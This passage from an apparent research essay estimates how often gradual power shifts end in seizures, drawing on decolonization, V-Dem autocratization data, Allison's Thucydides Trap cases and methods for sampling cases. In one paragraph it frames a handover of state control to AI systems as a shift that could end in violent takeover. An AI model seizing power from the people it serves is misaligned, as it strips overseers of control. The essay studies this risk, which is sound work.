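Decolonization would be a flawed source of reassurance even if every case were counted correctly. When Britain left the Gold Coast, it kept its own government, army, courts and territory, and no British minister risked exile or execution by signing the independence act. Charles I and the last Merovingian king, by contrast, had no other country to return to when they lost power.

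A little algebra shows how much this can matter. Suppose that keeping a territory is worth *V* to its ruler, that a war costs *C*, and that the ruler would win it with probability *p*. A ruler who can simply go home should fight only if *pV* > *C*. Now take a ruler who would also lose *L* (a home, a fortune, perhaps a life) by giving way or by being beaten. Fighting now offers a chance to save *L* as well, so it pays whenever

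*p*(*V* + *L*) > *C*.

If *V* is 10 and *C* is 5, the ruler with a home elsewhere fights only when the chance of winning is above 50%. If *L* is 40, the ruler without one fights at anything above 10%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a ruler who would lose more by giving way will fight at worse odds. *L* shrinks if the winners can make a believable promise of safety.

Algeria is a partial test of whether people resist a transfer of power more when they have more to lose, because the stakes differed within the losing side. Voters in mainland France could give up Algeria and keep everything else, and they approved the Evian Accords by a huge majority. Many settlers stood to lose their homes and livelihoods, and some joined a terrorist campaign to stop the agreement. The officers who rebelled fit this pattern less well, since most of them could have gone home.

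The data on plantations support the same conclusion. Ziltener and colleagues found more violence during decolonization in colonies with plantation economies, where owners had land they couldn't take with them. This is only a correlation, and Fiji had large plantations without significant colonial violence.

In Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, the white minority already ran the government and feared that Britain would insist on majority rule. It illegally declared independence in 1965 and then fought a long war to stay in power. In South Africa, the most important contrary case, the white government gave up power through negotiations between 1990 and 1994, even though most white South Africans had no other home country. Thousands of people died in political violence during those years, but the settlement protected property and civil servants' jobs, and it guaranteed the old ruling party seats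 in the first cabinet.

South Africa is therefore more reassuring evidence than Ghana or Canada about shifts in which the losers have nowhere to withdraw to. People who handed control of their own states to AI systems would be in that position, because they would have no home government outside the transfer. If rulers give way more easily when they keep a government at home, as the algebra suggests, a count of peaceful exits from empire would understate the risk that such a handover ends violently.

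## How often slides toward one-person or one-party rule end in a seizure

Most of the cases so far, including Britain and Algeria, are ones that somebody happened to think of. Nobody has made a full count of gradual power shifts, but political scientists have come close for one kind, the decline of a democracy toward rule by one person or one party. They call this autocratization, a substantial and sustained loss of democratic qualities. The largest count comes from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg. Its researchers search the records of nearly every country since 1900, so their list includes lesser-known cases, such as Madagascar in the late 1990s, as well as famous ones like Weimar Germany.

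V-Dem's *U-turns*, a policy brief from January 2025, reports that since 1994 democracy has broken down in 41 of the 49 slides whose outcome is known, or 84%. That figure is weaker support for the fear of gradual shifts than it looks, because a breakdown isn't the same as a seizure and the percentage depends on several decisions about what to count.

### From expert scores to episodes

V-Dem asks experts, typically five for each country and topic, to rate things like the fairness of elections. A statistical model combines their answers and estimates how uncertain the result is, given how much they disagree. The project adds facts from constitutions and other official documents. Its Electoral Democracy Index gives each country a score between 0 and 1 for each year.

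A computer program then searches the scores for episodes. Under the rules in *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024), a possible slide starts when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. It ends once the score rises by 0.03 in one year or by 0.10 over five years, or stays nearly flat for five years. The program also looks for moves toward democracy, and *Episodes of regime transformation* (Maerz, Edgell and colleagues) reports a combined 680 episodes in the two directions between 1900 and 2019.

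A small change in the rules for dating a slide can move its start by years, as in Turkey's case. *Keeping the Democratic Façade* (Lührmann and Lindberg, 2018), which used slightly different rules, dated the start of Turkey's slide to 2005, when its score fell by 0.019. The score fell from 0.69 in 2004 to 0.57 in 2012 and 0.34 in 2016. If a slide had to begin with a fall of at least 0.02, Turkey's would be dated to 2011.

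Democracy "breaks down" when V-Dem moves a country from its democratic categories to its autocratic ones. Many countries that cross this line still hold multiparty elections, but the elections are no longer free and fair.

### What the 84% leaves out

V-Dem counts 99 slides that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023, of which 64 began in 1994 or later. By 2023, 36 of those 64 had ended and 28 were still running. Democracy had already broken down in 13 of the 28 and had so far survived in the other 15.

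| Slides in democracies since 1994 | Broke down | Had not broken down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished by 2023 | 28 | 8 | 36 |
| Still running in 2023 | 13 | 15 | 28 |
| All | 41 | 23 | 64 |

The 49 slides with a known outcome must be the 36 finished ones plus the 13 ongoing ones in which democracy had already broken down. V-Dem uses a different denominator elsewhere in the same brief, where it says that democracy has returned after 54% of breakdowns, or in 42% of all slides, since 1994. Those percentages match 15 recoveries out of 28 breakdowns and 36 slides, so they cover only finished slides.

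Democracy broke down in 28 of the 36 finished slides, or 78%. The 84% figure is higher because V-Dem counts an ongoing slide as soon as democracy breaks down, but leaves it out for as long as democracy survives. If democracy survives ten years of a slide and breaks down in the eleventh, for example, the slide enters the count only in the eleventh year, as a breakdown.

The share of these 64 slides that end in breakdown must lie between 64% (41 of 64), if democracy survives in all 15 unresolved cases, and 88% (56 of 64), if it breaks down in all of them. To narrow that range, we would need a model of how the risk of breakdown changes as a slide gets older, since the slides still running may be younger than the finished ones.

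The brief cites an earlier study's estimate that "roughly 80%" of slides since 1900 ended in democratic breakdown. In the brief's own newer data, democracy survived only nine of the 84 slides with a known outcome, which implies a higher breakdown rate of 89%. Eight of those nine survivals came in the last 30 years, so democracy survived only one of the 35 slides that began before 1994.

Unresolved slides have sometimes ended in autocracy and sometimes stopped short of it. Lührmann and Lindberg, whose data ended in 2016, found 62 slides in democracies. Of these, 53 had led to autocracy and three, in Brazil, Poland and Moldova, were still running. Voters in Brazil and Poland have since removed the governments responsible, before democracy broke down. Lührmann and Lindberg also thought it an open question whether Viktor Orbán's "illiberal democracy" in Hungary would become authoritarian, and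 V-Dem now classes the country as an autocracy from 2018 onward.

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) has the newest figures, which run to the end of 2025. Of the 44 countries then sliding, 28 were democracies when their slides began, and democracy had broken down in 15 of those 28 (54%). This figure covers only slides that are still running, and V-Dem had identified eight of the 13 surviving democracies as sliding only in its last two reports, so the difference from the earlier 84% doesn't mean that the danger has fallen. Slides can also leave the list because a country has little further to fall, as Russia's and Turkey's did once their rulers had established stable autocracies.

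### How many slides had a decisive act

A breakdown means that a country's category on a scale changes from democracy to autocracy. A military coup can cause that change in a morning, but a government can also cause it by pressuring judges, election officials and newspapers for years. Serbia was a liberal democracy when its slide began around 2010 and had become an autocracy by 2014, without a coup or a new constitution.

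Lührmann and Lindberg sorted their 62 slides by how openly the leader had gained power. The totals below come from adding up their list of cases.

| How the leader gained power | Began by 1990 | Began after 1990 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took office illegally (coups, foreign invasions) | 17 | 9 | 26 |
| Took office legally, then greatly extended the office's powers (includes self-coups) | 9 | 4 | 13 |
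| Took office legally, then made minor formal changes | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Took office legally and made no formal change | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| Total | 29 | 33 | 62 |

A self-coup is a rapid, illegal power grab by a leader already in office. If every case in the top two rows involved a decisive act, then 39 of the 62 slides did, or 63%. Seven of those were really German invasions in the two world wars, and without them the share is 32 of 55, or 58%. The top two rows' share changed much more over time, falling from 90% of the slides that began by 1990 to 39% of the later ones.

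Even these figures overstate the support for the claim that slow shifts end in seizures, because many of the "slides" were not slow. Chile's runs from 1973 to 1974, so it covers little more than the coup and its aftermath. In all, 16 of the 39 cases fit within two calendar years. It makes more sense to count only the slides that touched at least three calendar years and to exclude the invasions. Of the 41 slides that remain, 19 (46%) involved an illegal takeover or a major extension of power. These include 10 of the 12 slides that began by 1990 and 9 of the 29 (31%) that began later.

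That 31% is probably the best estimate these data allow of the base rate for modern democracies, but it is rough. Some of the cases behind it don't belong there. Lührmann and Lindberg count a new constitution as a major extension of power, even if nobody used force to get it. Among the older cases, Sri Lanka's slide from 1977 to 1983 is in that row although its score never fell by more than 0.034 in a year, and Poland's slide from 1926 to 1931 began with a coup rather than ending in one. On the other hand, many of the newer slides were still under way in 2016 and may have ended in a seizure later.

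Opponents of the leader who had been gaining power also carried out several of the seizures. Niger's president Mamadou Tandja replaced the constitution in 2009 to stay in office, and soldiers overthrew him the next year. In 2006 the Thai army removed Thaksin Shinawatra, an elected prime minister whose critics accused him of undermining the country's institutions. A count of seizures by the rising side would leave out these cases, as it would Gustav III's coup in Sweden. They matter to anyone considering force to stop a slide, because research cited in V-Dem's brief found that removing such a leader by irregular means is the response most likely to end in breakdown.

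Lührmann and Lindberg also measured the largest one-year fall during each slide. The median was about 0.30 for slides in the two earlier periods and 0.10 for the later ones. Germany's slide fits the pattern that writers on AI have in mind. Small losses added up to 0.07 over ten years, and then came a fall of 0.27 in one year after Hitler took power. Turkey's and Russia's slides had no such sudden fall.

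Lührmann and Lindberg argue that seizing power openly has become riskier for leaders. When Gambia's president refused to accept an election defeat in 2016, neighbouring countries sent troops and he went into exile. Foreign donors often make aid conditional on multiparty elections, and stolen elections have set off mass protests. Leaders therefore learn to keep holding elections while weakening the institutions around them. Slides did become more gradual as democracy spread, which fits this explanation, but Lührmann and Lindberg call the statistical evidence tentative because it rests on only 62 cases. If they are right, the chance of a seizure depends heavily on how risky it is for leaders at the time, so a rate from the 1930s is a poor guide to the present.

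But a fast fall doesn't always involve a coup. The *Democracy Report* records a steep drop for the United States in 2025, on a related index that also covers courts and legislatures. Since 2000 only six countries have had a larger one-year drop. Five of those drops came with military coups and the sixth with a self-coup in Tunisia, while the American one happened under an elected president and left elections largely unaffected. El Salvador is even harder to classify. Its congress, which President Nayib Bukele's party controlled, replaced the judges of the highest court. Bukele then won a second term despite a constitutional ban on immediate re-election, and in 2025 congress abolished term limits. Researchers might disagree about whether replacing the judges was a seizure, because congress did it by vote.

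These slides are also quicker than most of the shifts in the earlier sections. Three-quarters of all the episodes Lührmann and Lindberg found, including those in countries that were already autocracies, lasted five years or less. In most recent cases the rising side already held the government and could give orders to the police and army, whereas Parliament had neither advantage over the early Stuart kings.

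### Lists of seizures

Other researchers start from the seizures. Goldsmith lists 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. Baturo and Tolstrup count 495 events in which a sitting leader took more power, involving 279 leaders in all. About half of the coup attempts in the Colpus dataset failed.

These lists leave out slides that ended without a seizure, so they can't show how likely a slide is to end in one. The tally of coups that Forethought cites has the same limitation.

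One slide can also contain several takeover events, so dividing events by slides could give a "chance" above 100%. A president might, for example, close a legislature one year and cancel an election two years later. The leaders in Baturo and Tolstrup's data averaged almost 1.8 events each.

A better way to use these lists would be to take V-Dem's slides and mark each one in which someone seized power or tried to. Counting only successful seizures would miss Brazil and South Korea. Brazil's slide ended when Jair Bolsonaro lost the 2022 election, and V-Dem treats the country as a democracy that avoided breakdown, but a court later convicted Bolsonaro of attempting a coup. In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and the attempt collapsed. If attempts during slides fail as often as coup attempts in general, a country in a slide is about twice as likely to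 face an attempt as to lose to one.

### Slides too small to count

Most earlier research looked only at democracies that had collapsed completely. In *A third wave of autocratization is here*, Lührmann and Lindberg (2019) criticise that work as biased because it leaves out countries where the decline stopped short of collapse. Kaufman (2025) likewise objects that counts of collapsed democracies miss a much larger number of slides that didn't end in collapse. V-Dem's method corrects much of this bias, but it still leaves out slides that stopped before the country had lost 0.10 on the index.

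The minimum size for a slide brings back the selection on the outcome that V-Dem's researchers set out to remove. In the ten years before Hitler took power, the Weimar Republic lost only 0.07. If a moderate government had come to power in 1933 and restored what the country had lost, the decline would have stayed under the minimum and V-Dem would have no German slide in those years. The Weimar decade is in the data because of how it ended. Any country that lost 0.07 over ten years and then recovered is missing from both the 62 slides and the 99.

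A little arithmetic shows how large the effect could be. Let *f* be the share of all slides that go on to lose 0.10, and *b* the share of those that break down. The chance that a slide which has only just begun will end in breakdown is then roughly

*f* × *b*.

Among finished slides since 1994, *b* is 0.78. If half of all slides reach 0.10, the chance at the start is 39%. If a quarter do, it is about 20%. Nobody has measured *f*. (The formula ignores weak democracies that break down after losing less than 0.10, and those would push the result up a little.)

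The higher figure, 78%, is valid only for countries that have already lost 0.10, so people who have noticed just the first small losses need the lower figure to judge how worried to be.

V-Dem's limit is reasonable because small changes in a score may reflect only disagreement among the experts. Nearly all the falls of 0.10 or more remain visible after allowing for that disagreement. Lührmann and Lindberg also report that their main findings hold up under a stricter limit, but that can't settle the matter, because the missing slides are the small ones. Under a looser limit, however, a score that dips by 0.03 and rises again would look like a slide and a recovery, and enough of those would make real slides seem safer than they are. Researchers should therefore publish the breakdown rate at several limits so readers can see how fast it changes.

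The limit also delays the discovery of slow slides. V-Dem added Croatia to its list only with the data for 2025, and then dated the start of the slide to 2012. In Cambodia, small yearly losses took about a decade to reach the limit. Until each country reached it, a researcher counting slides would have missed that country.

V-Dem tracks some smaller declines, in a watchlist of countries close to the limit and a group of "near misses" that have come at least halfway. Six of the ten newest slides had appeared in one of these two groups a year earlier. To estimate *f*, someone would have to follow the countries that reached the halfway point and count how many went no further.

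Other measures of democracy would change the totals again. Cassani (2024), in *Reassessing the Wave of Autocratization Hypothesis*, compares several and finds the current trend in all of them, although its apparent size varies with the measure.

### Slides that turned around

Many slides reverse. Nord, a V-Dem researcher, counts 102 turnarounds among 198 slides between 1900 and 2023, or 52%. The count covers all kinds of slides, including those that began in autocracies. An earlier version, by Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, ran to 2022 and found 98 turnarounds among 204 finished slides, with another 40 still running. The final share for all 244 will be between 40% and 57%, depending on how those 40 end.

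Reversals and breakdowns can both be common because the same country often has both. In 39 of the 44 turnarounds that began in democracies, democracy broke down first, and almost all of those countries became democracies again. Many breakdowns therefore don't qualify as decisive seizures, whether or not they began with a coup, because the losers soon recovered.

The totals depend on a rule that the recovery must start within five years of the end of the slide. Argentina's generals took power in 1966 and again in 1976, and each time military rule lasted about seven years. Only the first case counts as a turnaround, because democratic improvement began after five years in that case and after six in the second. The count also includes countries such as the Netherlands, where the German army ended democracy in 1940 and Allied armies made its return possible. Such reversals are weak evidence that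 a country can recover without outside military help.

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, doubt that the turnarounds last. They checked whether countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back kept their restored level of democracy for at least five years. About 82% did before 1994, but nearly 90% have not since then. The only two recent successes, Malawi and Mali, both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

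They give three main reasons. Judges and officials appointed by the old government stay in place and block reform, as in Poland, where the constitutional court has obstructed the new government. The winners may also like the powers they inherit. In Zambia, Hakainde Hichilema won the presidency in 2021 after promising to restore democracy, but V-Dem classified the country as an autocracy again in 2025. Finally, world conditions have become less favourable to democracy, as societies have grown more polarised and foreign propaganda has increased.

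The test is strict because a country can fail it by slipping below its restored level while remaining a democracy. It would also be unfair to any turnaround that finished less than five years before the data ended. Still, it is a reason to be careful about recording such countries as "reversal" and treating that outcome as final. As with Hirschman's figures for Chilean inflation, the ending depends on the year in which the researcher stops. In many of these countries, control passes back and forth, and neither side seems likely to keep it permanently.

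V-Dem's brief uses the turnarounds to argue for acting early. Successful reversals came on average about five years after the slide began, and no democracy had regained its earlier level after a slide of more than ten years, with the possible exception of Bolivia. (According to the 2026 report, Bolivia has been a democracy again since 2021.) The advice may well be sound, but this evidence for it is weaker than it looks. A slide that people reverse in its fourth year is short because they reversed it. Recoveries would therefore be more common among short slides even if the chance of reversing a slide were the same every year.

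### Whether rulers give up power by choice

When a slide reverses, a ruler who had gained control loses it. *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman, 2019) examines whether such rulers gave up power on purpose. It covers 294 moves to democracy since 1800, identified using six common definitions of democracy. For each move, Treisman summarized historians' accounts and rated how well they fitted several theories in which rulers choose to share power, for example to prevent a revolution or to persuade citizens to fight in a war.

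At least one of those theories probably fitted 24% to 36% of cases, depending on the definition of democracy. Denmark's Frederick VII, who accepted a constitution in 1848, is one of the clearer examples. Mistakes by the ruler probably contributed in 66% to 85% of cases. For example, Augusto Pinochet lost a referendum he had called in Chile, and Argentina's Leopoldo Galtieri lost a war he had started. Mikhail Gorbachev made concessions meant to strengthen the Soviet system, but they undermined it. Franco's followers in Spain accepted Juan Carlos as the next head of state because they trusted him to preserve the regime, but he helped dismantle it.

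In up to 40% of cases, democracy followed after somebody had forced the old rulers out, so force is common in shifts that spread power as well as in those that concentrate it. Where nobody used force, the ruler had often been trying to keep power and had misjudged how to do it. This weakens a comforting reading of those cases, that the rulers saw their time had passed and agreed to go.

V-Dem's brief describes recoveries that began with an autocrat's blunder as rare, which seems to conflict with Treisman's account. But that description applies to countries that had only recently lost their democracy, and the brief's example is a referendum the ruler expected to win. Treisman counts ten types of mistake, including ignoring unrest until it is too late and trusting the wrong successor.

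Such a broad definition risks hindsight bias. Treisman doesn't count a failed gamble as a mistake if it was the best choice available at the time. But that judgement has to rely on histories written by people who knew the result. It is easy to find an error in the last months of any government that fell, even though the same actions might have earned the leader a reputation for nerve if the government had survived.

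Treisman also studied only cases in which democracy arrived, and he acknowledges that this limits what he can conclude about causes. His 294 cases therefore leave out dictators who called a referendum, misjudged the public and stayed in power anyway.

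## How to draw a fair sample of power shifts

V-Dem can search for democratic slides because it has a score for nearly every country in every year since 1900. Nobody has such scores for the Frankish kingdom or Stuart England. Anyone who wants a base rate for older kinds of power shift has to build a list of cases from written history, and how they search will affect the rate they find.

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, faced this problem when he asked how often a rising state goes to war with the state it threatens to displace. His project published its cases and methods, and other scholars have since examined both closely. War between states is different from a seizure of control within one, so the project can't supply a seizure rate, but it is a good test of how people find their cases.

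### Allison's sixteen rivalries

The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* (2015) lists sixteen cases from the past five centuries in which a major rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power. Twelve of them ended in war. The file is named after Thucydides, the Greek historian who thought that Sparta's fear of a rising Athens made war between them inevitable.

According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, researchers found the project's cases by reading well-known general histories, such as Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, and noting every case in which the historians identified competition between major rising and ruling powers. They compared these histories with leading accounts of each case, and followed *The New Cambridge Modern History* where the accounts differed a lot. They counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least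 1,000 people a year.

The project's answer to the charge of selection bias is that it didn't take a sample. It looked for "the entire universe of cases", and a researcher who includes everything can't have chosen unfairly. The logic is sound, but it depends on the list being complete. (The project had also begun a second phase to look for more cases, including some among regional and lesser powers, which the original list didn't claim to cover.)

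Students and faculty at New York University repeated the work with the same question, method and literature as Harvard but found 21 cases instead of 16, so Harvard's list was evidently not as complete as the project's answer requires. The share of cases that ended in war changed much less. After leaving out three rivalries that it considered dynastic or religious, the NYU team counted 12 wars in 18 cases, or 67%. Leaving out two such rivalries from Harvard's list gives 10 in 14, or 71%. But both teams relied on the same histories, so their agreement can't show whether those histories leave out quiet cases.

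Steve Chan, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, thinks the list leaves out many power shifts. In *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations* (2021), he points out that, at least economically, Germany overtook Russia, Japan overtook Britain, France and Germany, and China has overtaken all five, without a war in any of these cases. He also says the list omits some wars, including the Opium Wars against China and the Spanish-American War.

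Chan doesn't recalculate the rate, but adding the nine pairs of countries in which one peacefully overtook the other would lower the share of wars from 75% to 48% (12 of 25). Adding Britain against China and the United States against Spain as two more wars would raise it to 52%. Allison could fairly reply that Japan's economy outgrew Germany's without threatening to displace Germany from anything. But then the rate depends heavily on what "threatened to displace" means, which the project never defined precisely.

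Searching for competition probably made the selection bias worse. Historians may find little competition to describe when a ruling power gives way early, but they will almost certainly find some when there is a war. Suppose that 40 power shifts took place and 12 ended in war, a rate of 30%. If historians described competition in all 12 wars but in only 4 of the 28 peaceful cases, a careful reader of their books would find 16 rivalries and 12 wars, as Allison's project did. This scenario is hypothetical, but nothing in the case file rules it out.

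In *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), a discussion of Chan's book, Jack Levy calls the book the most thorough critique of Allison so far. Levy, whose history of great-power war was among the project's sources, agrees with Chan that Allison misdescribes the First World War as a struggle between Britain and Germany. Their naval race was mostly over by 1912, and Germany was more afraid of Russia's growing strength. The war stays in the count under either description. But if Russia was the rising power, Germany was trying to stop a rival's rise, and the case would support the opposite conclusion about which side starts wars.

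Allison has conceded that the case file is too small to support laws or regularities. But Hanania notes in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* that Allison also wrote in the *Atlantic* that "judging by the historical record, war is more likely than not" between the United States and China. Even if the sixteen cases were a random sample of all such rivalries, twelve wars would be consistent with a true rate of war anywhere from about 48% to 93%.

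Modern cases are even scarcer, with only two on NYU's list from the period of today's rules-based international order. NYU stresses that no such war has happened under that order, but if the chance of war were still two in three, both cases would end peacefully one time in nine.

### Define a shift by how it begins

A better search would start with an entry rule that doesn't mention conflict. For example, the cases of the Frankish mayors and the Japanese shoguns leave open how often powerful deputies go on to take the throne. To study that question, the rule might add a monarchy to the list once somebody other than the monarch has chosen its chief officials for ten years in a row.

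An observer could apply this rule in the tenth year without knowing what happened in the eleventh. Nobody could apply a rule such as "the crown had entered its final decline" or "a constitutional crisis was building" without knowing the outcome, even though these phrases seem to describe how a shift began.

Like V-Dem's minimum size for a slide, the ten-year wait excludes some relevant cases, such as deputies whom the monarch dismissed in the third year and deputies who took the throne in the third year. The final rate will therefore apply only to deputies who have lasted ten years. Researchers could repeat the count with waits of five and twenty years to see how much the answer changes.

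The rule also needs a clause about how the deputy gained control, because the claim is about gradual shifts. Minamoto no Yoritomo won control of Japan in a civil war, so his government wouldn't qualify. The Fujiwara regents would probably qualify, because they gained their influence at court over generations.

### Search records that don't depend on drama

The next step is to list every monarchy in a chosen region and period, including kingdoms that neighbours later absorbed. Lists of rulers are good for this because each king takes up one line, whether his reign was uneventful or ended in murder. Registers of ministers, dated charters and military appointments can then help show who was in charge.

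A list of rulers isn't enough, because power often shifts gradually while the titles stay the same. Childeric III appears in a list of Frankish kings just as Charlemagne does, though he held little power. Researchers have to find out who made appointments, commanded the army and spent the revenue in each reign. This is slow work, and for many kingdoms the documents are gone. In those cases, the researcher should record "unknown" rather than "no shift".

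Checking every kingdom only once a century, say in 1500, 1600 and 1700, would catch nearly every shift that lasted a hundred years but only about one in five of those that lasted twenty. If short shifts end in a seizure more often than long ones, this will make seizures look rarer than they are. Researchers can correct for this bias by giving each twenty-year shift five times the weight of a hundred-year one, or avoid it by choosing some years at random and studying only the shifts that began in them.

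### Leave out cases where a seizure was impossible

A search like this will turn up many quiet cases, some of them useless. Neither the United States in 1900 nor Canada in 1890 had a social revolution, but nobody faults Skocpol for leaving them out of her book on revolutions. *The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz 2004) turns this intuition into the rule that a researcher should include a negative case only if the outcome was possible there.

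They connect the problem to a puzzle from the philosopher Carl Hempel. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven". A white shoe therefore fits the claim as well as a black raven does, but nobody would study ravens by looking at shoes. Similarly, a critic who wanted seizures to look rare could add 800 cases in which nobody had the means to seize anything. This would cut the rate in the 200-shift example from 10% to 2% without adding any information about the original 200.

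A seizure of power might count as "possible" if, when the shift entered the list, at least one side commanded armed men or had a realistic chance of winning some over. If 80 of the 180 quiet shifts failed this test, excluding them would raise the seizure rate from 10% (20 of 200) to 17% (20 of 120). Both rates would be correct, but only the higher one would apply to someone whose state has an army that might change sides.

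This rule is easy to misapply. A researcher who knows that no seizure occurred may conclude that none was possible. Gustav III carried out a royal coup in Sweden in 1772, though many people would have thought one impossible two years earlier.

If a state prevented seizures by never letting its ministers command troops, dropping it from the sample because a seizure was impossible would discard evidence that the safeguard worked. The researcher should list excluded cases separately, with the reason for each, so that readers can put some of them back.

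*Appendix F*, a guide to how one study chose its negative cases, notes that the principle works best when a theory sorts cases into clear types. The study had to adapt it for hypotheses about probabilities. A seizure is usually more or less likely rather than clearly possible or impossible, so the cut-off is partly a matter of judgement.

Instead of excluding cases, King and Zeng (2001) suggest in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* that researchers keep all the cases without war on the list and study only a small random share of them. Studies of war that compare every pair of countries include pairs like Burkina Faso and St Lucia, which have almost nothing to do with each other, so scholars often keep only the "politically relevant" pairs. King and Zeng think this is reasonable but point out that the answer then applies only to the pairs that remain.

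### Fix the dates and hide the endings

A researcher can find almost any ending in British history by changing the start and end dates, so they should set one rule for choosing dates in all cases before looking at any of them. Longer periods are more likely to include a seizure. At a steady risk of 2% a year, the chance of at least one seizure is 18% over ten years, 64% over fifty and 95% over a hundred and fifty.

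In Allison's case file, whether a case counts as war or peace can depend on the period it covers. The case on the Hapsburgs and the Ottoman Empire covers wars from 1526 to 1699, and two neighbouring empires might well have fought in that time whatever the balance of power between them. The case on Portugal and Spain counts as peaceful because the two signed a treaty in 1494, but they had fought for five years in the 1470s, so a slightly earlier start would have made it a war case. Following every case for the same number of years after it enters the sample, or reporting the risk per decade, would make such cases comparable.

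The people who decide whether a case qualifies shouldn't know how it ended. One researcher could prepare a file on each case that stops at the date of possible entry, with names removed where practical. Two coders would read the file separately and decide whether the case meets the rule. Other coders would record the endings only after the team had published the list of qualifying cases.

The coders' file on the Franks might stop in 697, ten years after one family had secured the office of mayor of the palace, and leave out Einhard's later portrait of the useless kings. Historians would still recognise the Franks, so coders could note which cases they recognised. The team could then check whether the coders had treated those cases differently.

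Hiding how each case ended would also help with vaguer judgements. Many theories hold that a rising state is dangerous only if it is "revisionist", meaning that it wants to overturn the existing order. Chan complains that scholars tend to apply this label afterwards, to countries that fought against the scholars' own side. Similarly, a historian who knows that Pepin deposed his king might find signs of ambition in Pepin's father that nobody noticed at the time.

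For each power shift, coders should record separately whether a seizure happened at any point, whether it ended the shift, and which side carried it out. If they use a single code for the ending, they will misclassify the Revolution of 1688 and Gustav III's coup.

### Allow for unfinished and related cases

Researchers can include each case for as long as the data cover it, instead of dropping shifts that are still under way when the data end or counting them as peaceful.

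Suppose that researchers follow 100 shifts for fifty years, and 10 end in a seizure while the other 90 continue. Of those 90, 40 began too recently for anyone to know more. The other 50 have a further fifty years of history, during which 5 end in a seizure. The risk was 10% in each half-century, so the chance of a seizure within a hundred years is

1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19%.

Counting the 40 recent shifts as peaceful would give 15% (15 of 100), and dropping them would give 25% (15 of 60). The 19% figure assumes that recent shifts will turn out like older ones, which may be wrong if the world has changed.

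Related cases are harder to deal with. In Allison's list, the emperor Charles V fights France in the second case and the Ottomans in the third. The two wars were connected. After Charles captured the French king Francis I in 1525, Francis sought an alliance with the Ottoman sultan Suleiman, who attacked Hungary the next year. The Hapsburgs are also the ruling power in the fourth case, against Sweden. Counting these as three independent tests of a theory about rising powers gives the Hapsburg cases a lot of weight in the result.

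Statisticians have a formula for how much information related cases really contain. If *n* cases fall into groups of *m*, and *ρ* measures how alike the endings within a group are (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are always the same), the cases are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. If Allison's sixteen cases came in groups of four with a *ρ* of 0.5, they would be worth about six. With a *ρ* of 0.9, the fourteen French territories in Africa that became independent in 1960 would be worth little more than one.

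Nobody knows *ρ* for power shifts, but a researcher can mark which cases shared a ruler, an ally or a foreign patron, or copied one another. They can then leave out one group at a time and see whether the rate changes much. *Just How Much of History Is Countable* (Carpenter, 2023) describes critics who object more broadly that wars, votes and protests aren't statistical samples at all. That is a reasonable objection to margins of error, which usually assume independent cases, but it has less force against a plain count of shifts and of those that ended in a seizure.

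### Choose how many cases to study

Once the list exists, researchers have to decide how much of it to study closely. These are the main choices for the example of 200 shifts, 20 of which ended in seizures.

| Design | What the researcher studies | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full count | All 200 shifts | No luck in the draw | Slow, so each case gets little attention |
| Random sample | 50 shifts drawn by lot | Fair without knowing any endings | Only about 5 seizures to learn from |
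| Stratified sample | 25 shifts from each of two regions | A well-documented region can't dominate | Needs the number of shifts in each region |
| Sample by outcome | All 20 seizures and 36 of the other 180 | Many seizures for little work | Needs every ending first, and gives the wrong rate until weighted |

A full count is best if the list is short enough. With a random sample of 50, the estimated rate would fall between 4% and 16% about 95% of the time. That is precise enough to reject the claim that slow shifts usually end in seizures, but not to distinguish a 5% risk from a 15% risk.

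Each case in a stratified sample needs to be weighted by the number of shifts it represents. Suppose that 50 of the 200 shifts were in Europe and 150 elsewhere, and the researcher drew 25 from each group. Each European case then represents two shifts, and each of the others represents six. If the sample included 2 seizures in Europe and 3 elsewhere, the estimated share of shifts that ended in seizures would be (2 × 2 + 3 × 6) / 200, or 11%.

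Very small random samples are close to useless for this purpose. In *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, Seawright and Gerring (2008) had a computer draw 500 random samples from a population whose scores ran from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.5. The averages of samples with 1,000 cases typically missed the true average by about 0.009. With five cases, they typically missed by about 0.128, fourteen times as much. The small samples weren't biased, since their errors cancelled out over many draws, but a researcher who draws only one sample can still be far off.

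A sample of five is even less reliable if the seizure rate is 10%. Five shifts drawn at random from the 200 would include no seizures 59% of the time. No sample of five could match the true rate, because the only possible results are 0%, 20%, 40% and so on.

### Weight a sample chosen by outcome

King and Zeng recommend choosing cases by their outcome when the outcome is rare and the researcher corrects for the selection afterwards, though political scientists often warn against the practice. Their example dataset has 303,814 records, each covering a pair of countries in one year. The pair was at war in only 1,042 of them (0.34%). A researcher who wants to add a new fact to the dataset could collect it only for the wars and a small random share of the peaceful records. This can save up to 99% of the variable costs and loses little accuracy. Medical researchers do the same when they compare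 all the patients who have a rare disease with a sample of people who don't.

The correction is to weight each case by 1 divided by its chance of being in the sample. In the 200-shift example, the researcher studies all 20 seizures, so each has a weight of 1. They study 36 of the 180 other shifts, or one in five, so each of those has a weight of 5. The raw sample suggests a seizure rate of 20 in 56, or 36%. With the weights it is

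20 × 1 / (20 × 1 + 36 × 5) = 20 / 200 = 10%.

This recovers the true rate only because the researcher already knew there were 180 quiet shifts. Researchers can't learn a base rate from a sample chosen by outcome, but they can use one to answer other questions with less work, such as whether a lost war makes a seizure more likely. Suppose 10 of the 20 seizures and 6 of the 36 quiet shifts followed a lost war.

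| | Seizures | Quiet shifts in the sample | Quiet shifts after weighting | Raw seizure rate | Weighted seizure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
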